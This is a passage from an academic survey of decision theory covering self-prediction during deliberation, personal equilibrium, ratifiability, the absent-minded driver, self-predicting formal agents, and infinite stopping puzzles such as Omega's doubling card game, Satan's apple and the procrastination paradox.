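Hájek also finds the consequences of the ban strange. At noon, the diner may think she is 50% likely to have red with dinner. Under the ban, she loses this probability when she starts to deliberate at seven, although she has learned nothing relevant to it, and regains one once she has decided. The ban also rules out some probabilities about other people's behaviour. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he cannot have a probability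 for her worrying, since it would equal his probability for going to Iraq.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, agrees with Spohn that beliefs about one's own act do not help to justify it, but he thinks we need them to explain how deliberation produces the act. On his account, the diner can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding, and these beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. This would explain why her probability for ordering red seems so unlike her probability for rain.

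Deciding and predicting both leave an agent with a view of the future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) says that this view rests on reasons for acting when the agent decides and on evidence when she predicts. In its example, a volunteer lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain that controls her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she can predict the walk without having decided to take it. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own options while deliberating, but think that part of the dispute is about the meaning of words such as "credence" (personal probability).

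The ban seems too strong if it is about what people can believe. Spohn's remark that the diner has no use for the probability is harder to dismiss. Rabinowicz suggests that she might use it to save time, by thinking little about wines she is unlikely to order, but this affects how she deliberates, not what either wine is worth.

### Present options and later choices

Most defenders of the ban apply it only to the options an agent is choosing between now. Levi treats a person's later choices like other people's choices, so the person may assign probabilities to them. Spohn says that "it's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter" makes sense as long as the decision is not yet due, although he takes it as a forecast about the situations he will face. Ledwig's *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (2005) also argues that the ban is best understood as covering acts the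 agent can perform now.

The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because a probability for a later choice can imply one for a present option. Suppose the professor has a 20% chance of writing the review if he accepts, and no chance if he declines. If he puts the overall chance of a review from him at 5%, he must think he is 25% likely to accept. But to decide whether to accept, he needs only the 20%, which is a probability for a later choice on the supposition that he accepts. The card player's r is the same kind of probability, so the ban doesn't affect the last section's calculations.

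*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good argument for a blanket ban on using self-prediction in deliberation, but holds that what an ideally rational and strong-willed person would do still has some importance for people who know they will fall short. On such a view, the professor may take his 20% into account, but it still matters that he ought to write the review.

### Forecasts that confirm or defeat themselves

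Spohn's argument that act probabilities have no role requires each option to have the same value whatever the agent expects to do, which is not always the case. Suppose a player will decide tonight whether to stop or continue. Stopping is worth 5 and continuing is worth 6, but either is worth 3 less if the player expects this afternoon to do the other, perhaps because the player will have made arrangements or told a friend.

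| What the player expects | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| To stop | 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| To continue | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 |

A player does best to do whatever they expect to do, whether that is stopping or continuing, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. The player can't use the usual procedure of working out the value of each option and then predicting that they will choose the better one, because the values depend on the prediction.

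The player might be unsure in the afternoon whether they will stop. Let p be the probability they give to stopping, and suppose they lose 3 times the probability they gave to the act they don't choose. Stopping is then worth 5 − 3(1 − p), and continuing is worth 6 − 3p. These are equal when p is 2/3, so a player who expects to stop with probability 2/3 has no reason to do otherwise. But this forecast is unstable, because a slightly higher p makes stopping better and a slightly lower p makes continuing better.

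Now suppose the player enjoys surprises, so the value of each act rises by 3 times the probability the player assigned to the other act. If p is the probability the player assigned to stopping, then stopping is worth 5 + 3(1 − p) and continuing is worth 6 + 3p.

| Expected chance of stopping | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 |

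A player who is sure of either stopping or continuing will want to do the opposite. The only stable forecast is a one-third chance of stopping. A player with that forecast is indifferent between the two options, so their preferences don't make them stop exactly a third of the time. They could do so by rolling a die and stopping on a one or a two.

If the player could expect to stop with probability 5/12 and then do so, they would get about 7.04 on average instead of 7. But given that expectation, continuing is worth 7.25 and stopping 6.75, so they would always continue and the expectation would be wrong.

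The player can still have a utility function over world histories, because the afternoon's expectation is part of each history.

### Personal equilibrium

Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, gives a general method for such cases. In the first of his model's two periods, the agent forms an expectation, a probability distribution over what will happen in the second. Utility may depend on this expectation and on what happens in both periods. A personal equilibrium is a combination of expectations and choices in which the expectation matches the results of the choices the agent will actually make. The agent must also maximise expected utility in each period, taking the earlier expectation as fixed in the second.

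This is consistent with the ban on predicting present choices, because the agent predicts a later choice, and by the time of that choice the expectation is a fact about the past. Where utility doesn't depend on expectations, personal equilibrium amounts to the sophisticated choice described earlier.

Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium exists if every set of options the agent might face in the second period is convex, meaning that an agent who can choose either of two lotteries can also choose any random mixture of them. The example of the player who enjoys surprises shows why convexity matters, since there is no equilibrium without the die. Kőszegi's model also assumes that utility is continuous and that the possible outcomes in any given problem form a compact set, so utility is bounded. The card game with an endless deck and unlimited payoffs does not meet these assumptions, and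 it may have no self-consistent plan.

There may also be several equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, study people who judge what they get against what they expected. Suppose a woman values a pair of shoes at 100, and the shoes cost 120. Relative to what she expected, each unit she gains adds one unit of utility and each unit she loses subtracts two.

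| What she expects | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | 100 − 120 = −20 | 120 − 2 × 100 = −80 |
| Not to buy | 100 − 120 + 100 − 2 × 120 = −160 | 0 |

If she expects to buy the shoes, she buys them, because going home without them would feel like a loss. If she doesn't expect to buy them, she keeps her money, because spending it would feel like a loss. With these numbers, either expectation is self-fulfilling at any price between about 67 and 150.

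Kőszegi and Rabin propose that a person adopts the equilibrium she likes best in advance, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. The woman would then plan not to buy, since not buying is worth 0 and buying is worth −20. The player who dislikes acting against expectation would plan to continue, which is worth 6 rather than 5.

Kőszegi does not impose this rule in his own paper. A pessimist may be too listless to exercise or study, and so end up with the kind of life she expected. If she had been optimistic, she would have had the energy to do both, and her expectations would also have been correct. She may see that optimism would be better but be unable to adopt it. The rule is reasonable for plans a person can simply make, such as whether to buy shoes, but less so for a general outlook on life.

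### When an agreed utility function is not enough

The wine owner in the last section had trouble with her plan because her utility function changed overnight. The same trouble can arise with a fixed utility function if it depends on what she expects to choose. In Kőszegi's example, a diner gets 3 from expecting a light meal and eating a rich one, 2 from expecting a light meal and eating it, 1 from expecting a rich meal and eating it, and 0 from expecting a rich meal and eating a light one. Whichever meal she expects, she will order the rich one, so she can't honestly expect to eat light. Her only equilibrium is to expect the rich meal and eat it, which gives her 1, although she would have agreed at every moment that expecting and eating the light meal was better.

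Options that nobody takes can also matter. An athlete is recovering from knee surgery, and her utilities depend on both what she expects to do and what she does.

| What she expects | Trains hard alone | Trains half-heartedly | Doesn't train | Hires a trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To train hard alone | 16 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| To train half-heartedly | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Not to train | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
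| To hire a trainer | 13 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Suppose there is no trainer. If she expects to train hard, she will train half-heartedly, and if she expects to train half-heartedly, she won't train. Unless she randomises, the only expectation she will fulfil is that she won't train, and not training is worth 4. Now suppose she can hire a trainer but can't train half-heartedly. If she expected not to train, she would hire the trainer, and if she expected to hire the trainer, she would train hard alone. She ends up training hard alone, which is worth 16. To predict her behaviour, we have to know what she would do if she had different expectations.

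Expectations can also make information valuable when it can't affect any decision. An employee who will get a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000 may want to know now which it is, if she would mind a disappointment later more than she would enjoy a pleasant surprise. Kőszegi proves that if an agent has no such preferences about information, has no conflict between its earlier and later selves, and is indifferent between its equilibria whenever there are several, then some utility function over physical outcomes alone predicts everything it does.

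The model assumes that people predict their own behaviour correctly. Kőszegi thinks this is less demanding than the usual assumption in game theory, where players must predict one another. That comparison seems fair, but in the experiment in the last section, few people chose as if they could foresee their own later choices. An agent that predicts itself badly may never reach an equilibrium.

### Ratifiability

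In the examples so far, the forecast changes what the options are worth, but it can also be evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

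Jeffrey's original theory values an act by how good the news of it would be. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey added a further test, called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility assuming the agent has finally decided on it.

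If the agent has decided to take one box, the million is 99% likely to be there. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If the agent has decided to take both, the chance of the million is 1%. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so the decision to take both is ratifiable.

The test assumes that an agent could decide one thing and do another. The agent has to consider taking both boxes after deciding to take one, which could happen through a slip or a last-minute change of mind. The test requires only a supposition about which decision has been made, not an unconditional probability for either act, so someone who accepts Spohn's ban can still use it.

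Ratifiability and personal equilibrium have the same structure, since an option meets either condition only if it still looks best once the agent takes it as settled. They also share some problems. Stopping and continuing are both ratifiable for the player who is worse off for acting against expectation, so the test doesn't determine which to choose. Neither option is ratifiable for the player who enjoys surprises.

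In a well-known story, a man has no ratifiable act even though he cares only about survival. Death tells him in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death has already chosen either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a forecast of where the man will be. If the forecast is 90% reliable and he decides to stay in Damascus, he has a 10% chance of surviving there and would have a 90% chance in Aleppo. If he decides on Aleppo, the figures are reversed.

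Rabinowicz uses this story against the ban on predicting present choices. As the man begins to favour Damascus, he becomes more confident that he will stay, and so more confident that Death will be there, which makes Aleppo attractive. We can explain his wavering if his probabilities for his options change as he deliberates. He stops wavering only when he thinks he is equally likely to choose either city. His estimate of his chances of survival in each city depends on what he expects to do, even if a defender of the ban could call his wavering psychology. Spohn's claim that such probabilities play no role therefore fails here.

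### The absent-minded driver

The value of a choice can depend on the agent's other choices even when the agent has no feelings about its expectations and nobody is predicting it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1997 with the example of a man driving home at night. He will pass two junctions. Leaving at the first takes him to a dangerous district, worth 0. Leaving at the second takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

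He makes a plan before setting out. Always leaving gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. He could also choose at random, continuing with probability p at each junction. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3.

Suppose instead that he planned always to continue, and he is now at a junction. He will see both junctions, so he thinks there is an even chance that this is the second. Leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from continuing. But he calculated this value by assuming that he would continue at the other junction. If he reasons this way at every junction, he will leave at the first one and get 0.

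More generally, suppose he believes he continues with probability q at the other junction. Then q determines both how likely he is to have reached the second junction and what continuing is worth if he is at the first. He always sees the first junction and sees the second with probability q, so his probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + q). Leaving is then worth 4q/(1 + q), and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

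| Chance of continuing at the other junction | Value of leaving here | Value of continuing here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only his original plan, to continue with probability 2/3, passes this test. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this way of calculating, also in 1997, arguing that the driver controls only the junction where he is. The value of 1.6 is higher than the original 4/3 because the calculation averages over visits to junctions, so journeys that continue past the first junction count twice.

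Piccione and Rubinstein had considered a different calculation, in which the driver keeps the same probabilities for where he is but changes his behaviour at both junctions together. If he planned to continue with probability 2/3, he thinks he is 60% likely to be at the first junction. His expected payoff from continuing with probability p at any junction he reaches is then 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p). This is highest when p is 1/3, so he would want to change his plan, although he could have foreseen everything he has learned.

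The calculation favoured by Aumann and his coauthors seems better, because the other one changes what the driver does at both junctions but keeps beliefs based on the old plan. However, their calculation can only be used to test a plan, because at q = 2/3 the driver is indifferent between leaving and continuing. He still has to get the probability of 2/3 from the plan he made at the start.

### Agents that predict themselves

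Researchers who design formal agents have to decide how an agent should use its beliefs about its own actions when it evaluates a choice. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) give the agent a model that assigns probabilities to its own actions, to what it will observe and to hidden facts about the world. An evidential agent treats its action as evidence about the hidden facts, while a causal agent considers only what the action causes.

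The model must give every action a positive probability, since the agent can't condition on something it considers impossible. This requirement resembles Levi's view that an agent can only deliberate about options it might take, but it uses the numerical probabilities that Levi rejects. The probabilities can't be quite accurate, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic. Everitt, Leike and Hutter accept this inaccuracy and assume the model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent.

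For a single decision, conditioning on the action is straightforward. If more decisions will follow, an evidential agent can condition either on its next action alone or on its whole future policy. These two methods can lead to different actions, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter show with the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent first chooses whether to pay a doctor to remove any parasite it has. If it doesn't pay, it may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it.

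Suppose half the population has the parasite. Carriers always meet a kitten, and healthy people meet one 20% of the time. When they meet one, 80% of carriers and 20% of healthy people pet it. The disease lowers utility by 10, visiting the doctor lowers it by 3, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. A visit to the doctor leaves no time for kittens and is not evidence about whether one has the parasite.

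The two kinds of evidential agent make different choices about the doctor, but both would leave a kitten alone. An agent that has met a kitten is 95% likely to be a carrier if it pets it and 56% likely if it doesn't, so petting is worth about −8.5 and not petting −5.6.

| What the agent conditions on | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Its next action | −3.3 | −3 |
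| Its whole policy | −1.7 | −3 |

An agent that conditions only on its next action has a 60% chance of meeting a kitten if it skips the doctor, which gives an expected value of about −3.3 (0.6 × −5.6). An agent that conditions on its whole policy also takes into account that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. Only 20% of carriers act in line with this policy, but 96% of healthy people do, mostly because they never meet a kitten. The agent therefore puts its chance of being a carrier at 17% and stays at home.

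This is hard to accept as advice because the agent's policy does nothing to remove the parasite. The agent only thinks it is less likely to be infected because of how it would treat a kitten it may never meet. A causal agent doesn't have to choose between fixing only its next action and fixing its whole policy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that both give it the same beliefs about what it will observe next, because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about anything earlier.

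A causal agent still has to predict its later actions. In one example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will charge it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent expects that it would take both boxes without the contract. If the prediction hasn't been made yet, the agent buys the contract, because it makes taking one box the better choice and the predictor will foresee this. With a perfect predictor, the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. An evidential agent expects to take one box anyway, so it doesn't buy the contract.

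Everitt, Leike and Hutter require a policy to be optimal at every step, given that the agent will follow it later. Without this requirement, one might worry that an agent that conditions on its policy could prevent rain by planning to do something very unlikely if it rains. They answer that the agent would usually have no reason to carry out this plan once it was raining, so the requirement rules out most such tricks.

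Other formal agents use self-prediction instead of planning. AIXI chooses by searching through everything it might do later. Catt and colleagues' *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) describes a variant, Self-AIXI, that learns to predict its own behaviour from its past actions. It values each available action by assuming that it will act as predicted afterwards, then takes the action with the highest value. That choice gives it more evidence about its own behaviour. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. Some assumptions are needed because an agent that wrongly expects to do badly after some action may avoid that action and never discover its mistake.

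An agent that predicts its own actions can learn what it will do only if one of its hypotheses matches its own policy. But the policy is calculated from the hypotheses, so it may be too complicated to be one of them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and two coauthors, constructs a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class, and applies the result to agents that predict themselves.

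Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), study agents that predict their own actions together with everything else they observe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two of these agents must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice it does, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If it regards the other's choice as independent of its own, defecting is better whatever the other does.

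## Finding a stopping point when one more step always looks better

In most of the last section's examples, the agent could find a forecast of its own choices that it would then fulfil, sometimes by rolling a die. In the card game with an endless deck, the player can find no such forecast, even though nothing in the game depends on a predictor or on the player's feelings about expectations. To show this, we first have to specify what Omega doubles.

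### What Omega doubles

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the 2009 discussion, pointed out that Omega's offer is contradictory if the prize covers the player's whole expected future. Suppose Omega promises that this future, with later draws included, will be worth 2 after one star and 4 after a second. If the player is sure to draw again, the future after the first star is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which contradicts the promised value of 2.

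More generally, let c be the value of the player's future at some point, including all later draws. The player is sure to draw the next card. A star, which has probability 0.9, would turn c into 2c, and a skull means death, which is worth 0. Then c = 0.9 × 2c = 1.8c, so the only finite value that Omega can keep doubling in this way is c = 0.

Nesov suggested a weaker promise, in which a star guarantees that the future will be worth at least a stated amount. Omega might then have to provide the value while the player is still drawing, for example by helping other people, so the player would have no reason to stop. Outlawpoet had imagined much the same thing.

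The game is more troubling if Omega doubles only the stopping value, the utility the player gets by leaving now. This value starts at q, rises to 2q after one star and to 4q after two. The promise doesn't depend on later draws, so Omega can keep it whatever the player does next.

### Why no plan is self-consistent

A player who plans to stop after n draws has a 0.9ⁿ chance of surviving to leave with 2ⁿq, so the plan's expected utility is 1.8ⁿq. Here are some values when q is 1.

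| Cards the player will take | Chance of surviving | Stopping value at the end | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 35% | 1,024 | 357 |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 10¹⁵ | about 6 × 10¹² |
| No limit | 0% | none | 0 |

Wei Dai, another commenter, described a player who draws cards to win extra years of life. Each draw takes ten seconds and has an even chance of killing the player. If utility is just seconds of life, drawing forever has an expected utility of 10/2 + 20/4 + 30/8 + ... = 20. But if the prizes grow fast enough, stopping after n + 1 cards is better than stopping after n, for every n. Wei Dai asked what such a player should do.

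Nesov had warned against carrying a step-by-step argument to infinity. For example, an infinite string of digits might be worth the number of 1s in it if it consists of some number of 1s followed by 2s forever, and 0 otherwise. Adding a 1 to the front of a string that ends in 2s forever always improves it, but a string of only 1s is worth 0. One therefore has to evaluate the infinite string as a whole.

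This explains why drawing forever is a bad plan, but not which plan to follow instead. We can prove by contradiction that the card player has no self-consistent plan.

1. At a position with stopping value s, the player could stop and get s. The plan must therefore make the position worth at least s, or the player would not want to follow it.
2. A star leads to a position with stopping value 2s, which by the same argument is worth at least 2s. Drawing is therefore worth at least 0.9 × 2s = 1.8s, which is more than s.
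3. The player therefore never wants to stop, at any position.
4. But a player who never stops draws a skull sooner or later, with probability 1, and gets 0. The first position is then worth 0, although by step 1 it is worth at least q.

The proof also covers plans that choose at random. If drawing is strictly better than stopping, the player won't want to give stopping any probability.

DanArmak and outlawpoet had each found half of this result, one arguing that a plan to stop won't last and the other that a plan to draw forever isn't worth starting.

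The contradiction disappears if Omega announces a last offer. Suppose there will be exactly 100 offers. At the last one, drawing is worth 1.8s, so the player draws. At the one before, drawing is worth 0.9 × 1.8 × 2s = 3.24s, so the player draws then too, and the same calculation applies to every earlier offer. Taking all 100 cards is therefore optimal and self-consistent, but that doesn't make it attractive, since the player has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving.

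### Conchis's nine cards

Conchis showed how a player can accept Omega's doublings and still stop, by distinguishing V from the function that guides choice. Suppose Omega doubles V, which starts at 1 and is 0 for death. The player maximises the expected natural logarithm of V + 1, which rises more slowly as V grows. Death still has a utility of ln(0 + 1) = 0.

| Stars so far | V | Utility of stopping | Expected utility of one more card |
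|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.833 | 3.147 |
| 8 | 256 | 5.549 | 5.616 |
| 9 | 512 | 6.2403 | 6.2392 |

The player takes nine cards and refuses the tenth, because stopping is very slightly better than taking it. The table compares stopping only with taking a single card, so it does not show whether taking several more could be better.

If the player's utility is u and a star would add g to it, another card has an expected utility of 0.9 × (u + g), which is more than u only if g is greater than u/9. Doubling V adds slightly less than ln 2 (about 0.6931) to the utility. After nine stars, u/9 is about 0.6934, and it grows with each further star. Every later card would therefore lower expected utility, and so would a series of them.

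Conchis's player isn't especially cautious, since taking nine cards means a 61% chance of dying. The number of cards worth taking also depends on the starting value of V. Conchis calculated that if V starts at 1,000, a player with the same utility function should refuse even the first card, because 0.9 × ln 2,001 is about 6.84, which is less than ln 1,001, about 6.91.

The logarithm gives the player a best stopping point only because Omega doubles V. If Omega offered a prize that doubled the logarithm instead, one more star would always look better, as in the original game. After nine stars, for example, the next star would have to raise V from 512 to 263,168. Whether the player has a best stopping point therefore depends on the schedule of prizes.

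### When a best stopping point exists

The theory of optimal stopping grew out of statistics, where an investigator has to decide when to stop collecting data. Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of random observations, a reward for stopping after each one, and a reward for never stopping. The reward for stopping may depend on everything observed so far. In the card game, the reward for never stopping is 0.

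In one of the book's exercises, a burglar adds to his loot with each burglary but loses everything if somebody catches him. Suppose each burglary brings in 1 and he escapes 90% of the time. If he has x, one more burglary leaves him with an expected 0.9 × (x + 1), which is more than x only while x is below 9. He should retire once he has 9. The card player faces the same odds but has no such threshold, because doubling makes the next prize grow in proportion to the possible loss.

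The burglar can use the one-stage look-ahead rule, which is to continue if taking exactly one more step and then stopping would be better than stopping now. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of Ferguson's book, proves that this rule is optimal if the problem has a fixed last stage and is monotone. In a monotone problem, once the rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage. The card game counts as monotone because the rule never calls for stopping.

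The rule, then, correctly leads the player to take every card when there are 100 offers, but leads to certain death when the deck is endless. The chapter describes two other problems in which the rule always favours continuing, and calls it "the worst of all stopping rules" for them. The rule can also lead the player to stop too early. If stopping at stage n earns 1/(n + 1) and never stopping earns 2, it favours stopping at once for a reward of 1.

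*Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (1983) uses a theorem by David Siegmund that guarantees an optimal stopping rule if two conditions hold. First, the expected reward must be finite for an agent who knows all the observations in advance and always stops at the best moment. Second, the reward for never stopping must equal the limit of the rewards for stopping later and later or, if these keep fluctuating, the highest level they keep coming back to.

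The card game meets the limit condition, because a player who never stops eventually dies and gets 0, which is also the value of stopping once dead. But it fails the foresight condition, because a player with perfect foresight would stop just before the first skull, for an expected reward of 0.1 × (1 + 1.8 + 3.24 + …), which is infinite. With conchis's logarithmic utility, that player's expected utility is only about 6.4, so the game meets both conditions. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a game can have a best stopping point even if the utility function is unbounded.

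*Optional stopping* describes a game whose value can't be determined by the usual method for solving such problems. A player wins or loses 1 on each toss of a fair coin and may stop at any time. Let V be the value of the game from any point, measured relative to the player's current winnings. Then V = max(0, ((V − 1) + (V + 1))/2) = max(0, V), which is true for every V of at least 0. The corresponding equation for the card game, v = max(1, 1.8v), where v is the value of a position divided by its stopping value, has no finite solution. With unlimited credit, a player in the coin game can be sure of getting 1 ahead eventually, or 1,000 ahead, so again there is no best plan. If both sides have limited funds and the game ends when either runs out, every stopping rule has an expected gain of 0.

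A more general condition, upper semicontinuity, applies to agents that choose policies and have utility functions over infinite histories. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and two histories count as close when they agree for a long time before they differ, then the set of histories is compact. This means that any infinite list of histories contains an infinite sublist that converges to some history. A utility function u is upper semicontinuous if utility never suddenly drops in the limit, meaning that when a list of histories converges to h, their utilities can't all stay above u(h) by some fixed amount.

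An upper semicontinuous function on a compact set has a maximum, and with such a utility function, an optimal policy exists too. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the supremum, and a subsequence of it converges to a policy. Because expected utility doesn't drop in the limit, this policy attains the supremum. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet the condition because rewards in the distant future add almost nothing to the sum.

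In the card game, the histories in which a player draws n stars and then leaves converge, as n grows, to one in which the player draws stars forever. Their utilities are 1, 2, 4 and so on, so any finite utility for drawing stars forever would be lower than the utility of leaving after enough stars.

### Ever-better wine and Satan's apple

The philosopher John Pollock posed a simpler puzzle in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. When should we drink it?

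Suppose a woman owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving. Drinking it after n days is worth 10 − 10/(n + 1), and never drinking it is worth 0. Waiting 9 days gives 9, waiting 99 days gives 9.9, and waiting one more day is always better. Her preferences never change, unlike those of the wine owner who couldn't wait two days, but she still has no self-consistent plan, for the same reason the card player has none.

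The wine example meets the foresight condition, since nothing is worth more than 10, but it fails the limit condition. The utility of drinking the wine approaches 10 as the owner waits longer, yet never drinking it is worth 0. So a bounded utility function does not guarantee a best stopping point. We could satisfy the limit condition by giving never drinking a utility of 10, but then never drinking the wine would be the owner's best option.

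A small risk solves the problem more naturally. If there is a 2% chance each day that somebody knocks the bottle over, the expected value of waiting n days is 0.98ⁿ × (10 − 10/(n + 1)), which is highest after seven days, at about 7.6. In the card game, even a 10% risk at each step would not create a stopping point, because the prizes double.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss several puzzles of this sort. In one, God lets Donald Trump leave Purgatory for a day in Hell followed by two days in Heaven. Each time he finishes a day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts every time and so spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and his coauthors say Donald's mistake is to ignore which later offers he will accept, which is also outlawpoet's point.

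Their main example avoids this mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take any she likes. Nothing bad happens if she takes finitely many, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider piece 1 by itself. If she takes finitely many others, she can take piece 1 too and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have more apple. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all.

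Suppose first that Eve must choose all her pieces at once. She has no best set of pieces, because any finite set would be better with one more. Arguments like Satan's work only when there is a best option. For example, if somebody is choosing among finitely many outfits, and green trousers would improve any outfit that lacks them, the best outfit must include them. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases an agent need not choose the better option on each separate question. Eve should just take a large finite number of pieces, even though she could have done better however many she took.

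If she chooses one piece at a time, what she should do depends on how each choice affects the later ones. If taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is certain that her present choice won't affect later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she should take every piece, even though this gets her expelled.

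Arntzenius and his coauthors make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers, who sit in separate cubicles and each decide whether she takes one particular piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and Eve will be better off with piece 37 whatever they decide. An evidential decision theorist might tell the adviser to refuse the piece, because refusing would be evidence that similar advisers will refuse too. Arntzenius and his coauthors reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists.

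Unlike the card player, Eve has a self-consistent plan, which is to take every piece. If she expects to take every later piece, she still does better to take the present one, whereas a card player who expects to draw forever does better to leave. If refusing a piece ended the offers, Eve could save herself at any point by refusing, and she would have no self-consistent plan either.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

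Even a finite series of attractive offers can end somewhere terrible. *The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) starts with a person who has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and otherwise dies within an hour. For a penny, Omega will replace a lifespan of L years with one of 10^L years, but multiply the chance of getting it by 99.9999%. The first trade lowers the chance from 80% to 79.99992%.

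Omega then keeps repeating the offer for free. After about 2.3 billion offers, the person has one chance in 10^1000 of an unimaginably long life and is otherwise about to die. Omega will restore the original 80% gamble for another penny, which would leave the person two pennies poorer if they pay.

With a fixed number of offers, a best plan exists. If each longer life is worth enough more than the last to make up for the slightly lower chance of survival, the best plan is to accept every offer. A player who rejects that plan can't object that the offers never end, and must either refuse some particular offer or give up maximising expected utility. Any refusal seems odd, because it means passing up an exponentially longer life to avoid losing a millionth of one's chance of survival.

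Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who had used it against unbounded utility functions. If the utility of a lifespan has no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some lifespan is long enough that one should give up the 80% gamble for that probability of living it. Yudkowsky broke this exchange into small steps, each of which looks worth taking. He found the result confusing and did not offer a solution.

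The dilemma also arises in the card game. Even if we found a convincing reason to ignore infinite plans, a player facing 100 offers would still have to either accept a 1 in 38,000 chance of survival or revise the utility function.

### The procrastination paradox

Sometimes an optimal plan is easy to find, but an agent that trusts itself may never carry it out. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. It may press on any day, and no day is better than another, so pressing today and pressing next Tuesday are both optimal plans.

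If the agent trusts its later self to press, it is indifferent today between pressing and waiting. If it waits whenever it is indifferent and has the same trust every day, it will never press, a result known as the procrastination paradox.

Upper semicontinuity guarantees that a utility function has an optimum, but some functions without it have one too. Suppose a history is worth 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Histories in which the agent presses on later and later days are all worth 1, but they converge to a history in which it never presses, which is worth 0. The function is therefore not upper semicontinuous, yet pressing on any day is optimal.

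The paradox would not arise if the agent predicted itself correctly. An agent that knew it would wait every day would value waiting at 0 and pressing at 1, so it would press. Never pressing is therefore not a self-consistent plan, but pressing at the first opportunity is. The agent mistakenly assumes its later self will press, without checking whether the rule they both follow ever leads to pressing.

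The problem matters for artificial agents that must decide whether to trust their successors. Suppose an agent waits only if it can prove that it or a successor will eventually press the button. Today's agent might reason that tomorrow's agent will either press or wait, and that if tomorrow's agent waits, it will have proved that a successor will press. Today's agent trusts that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true, so it concludes that somebody will press the button either way, and it waits. All its successors reason the same way, so none of them presses the button.

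The mistake is assuming that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that assumes this anyway can "prove" that somebody will press a button that nobody ever presses.

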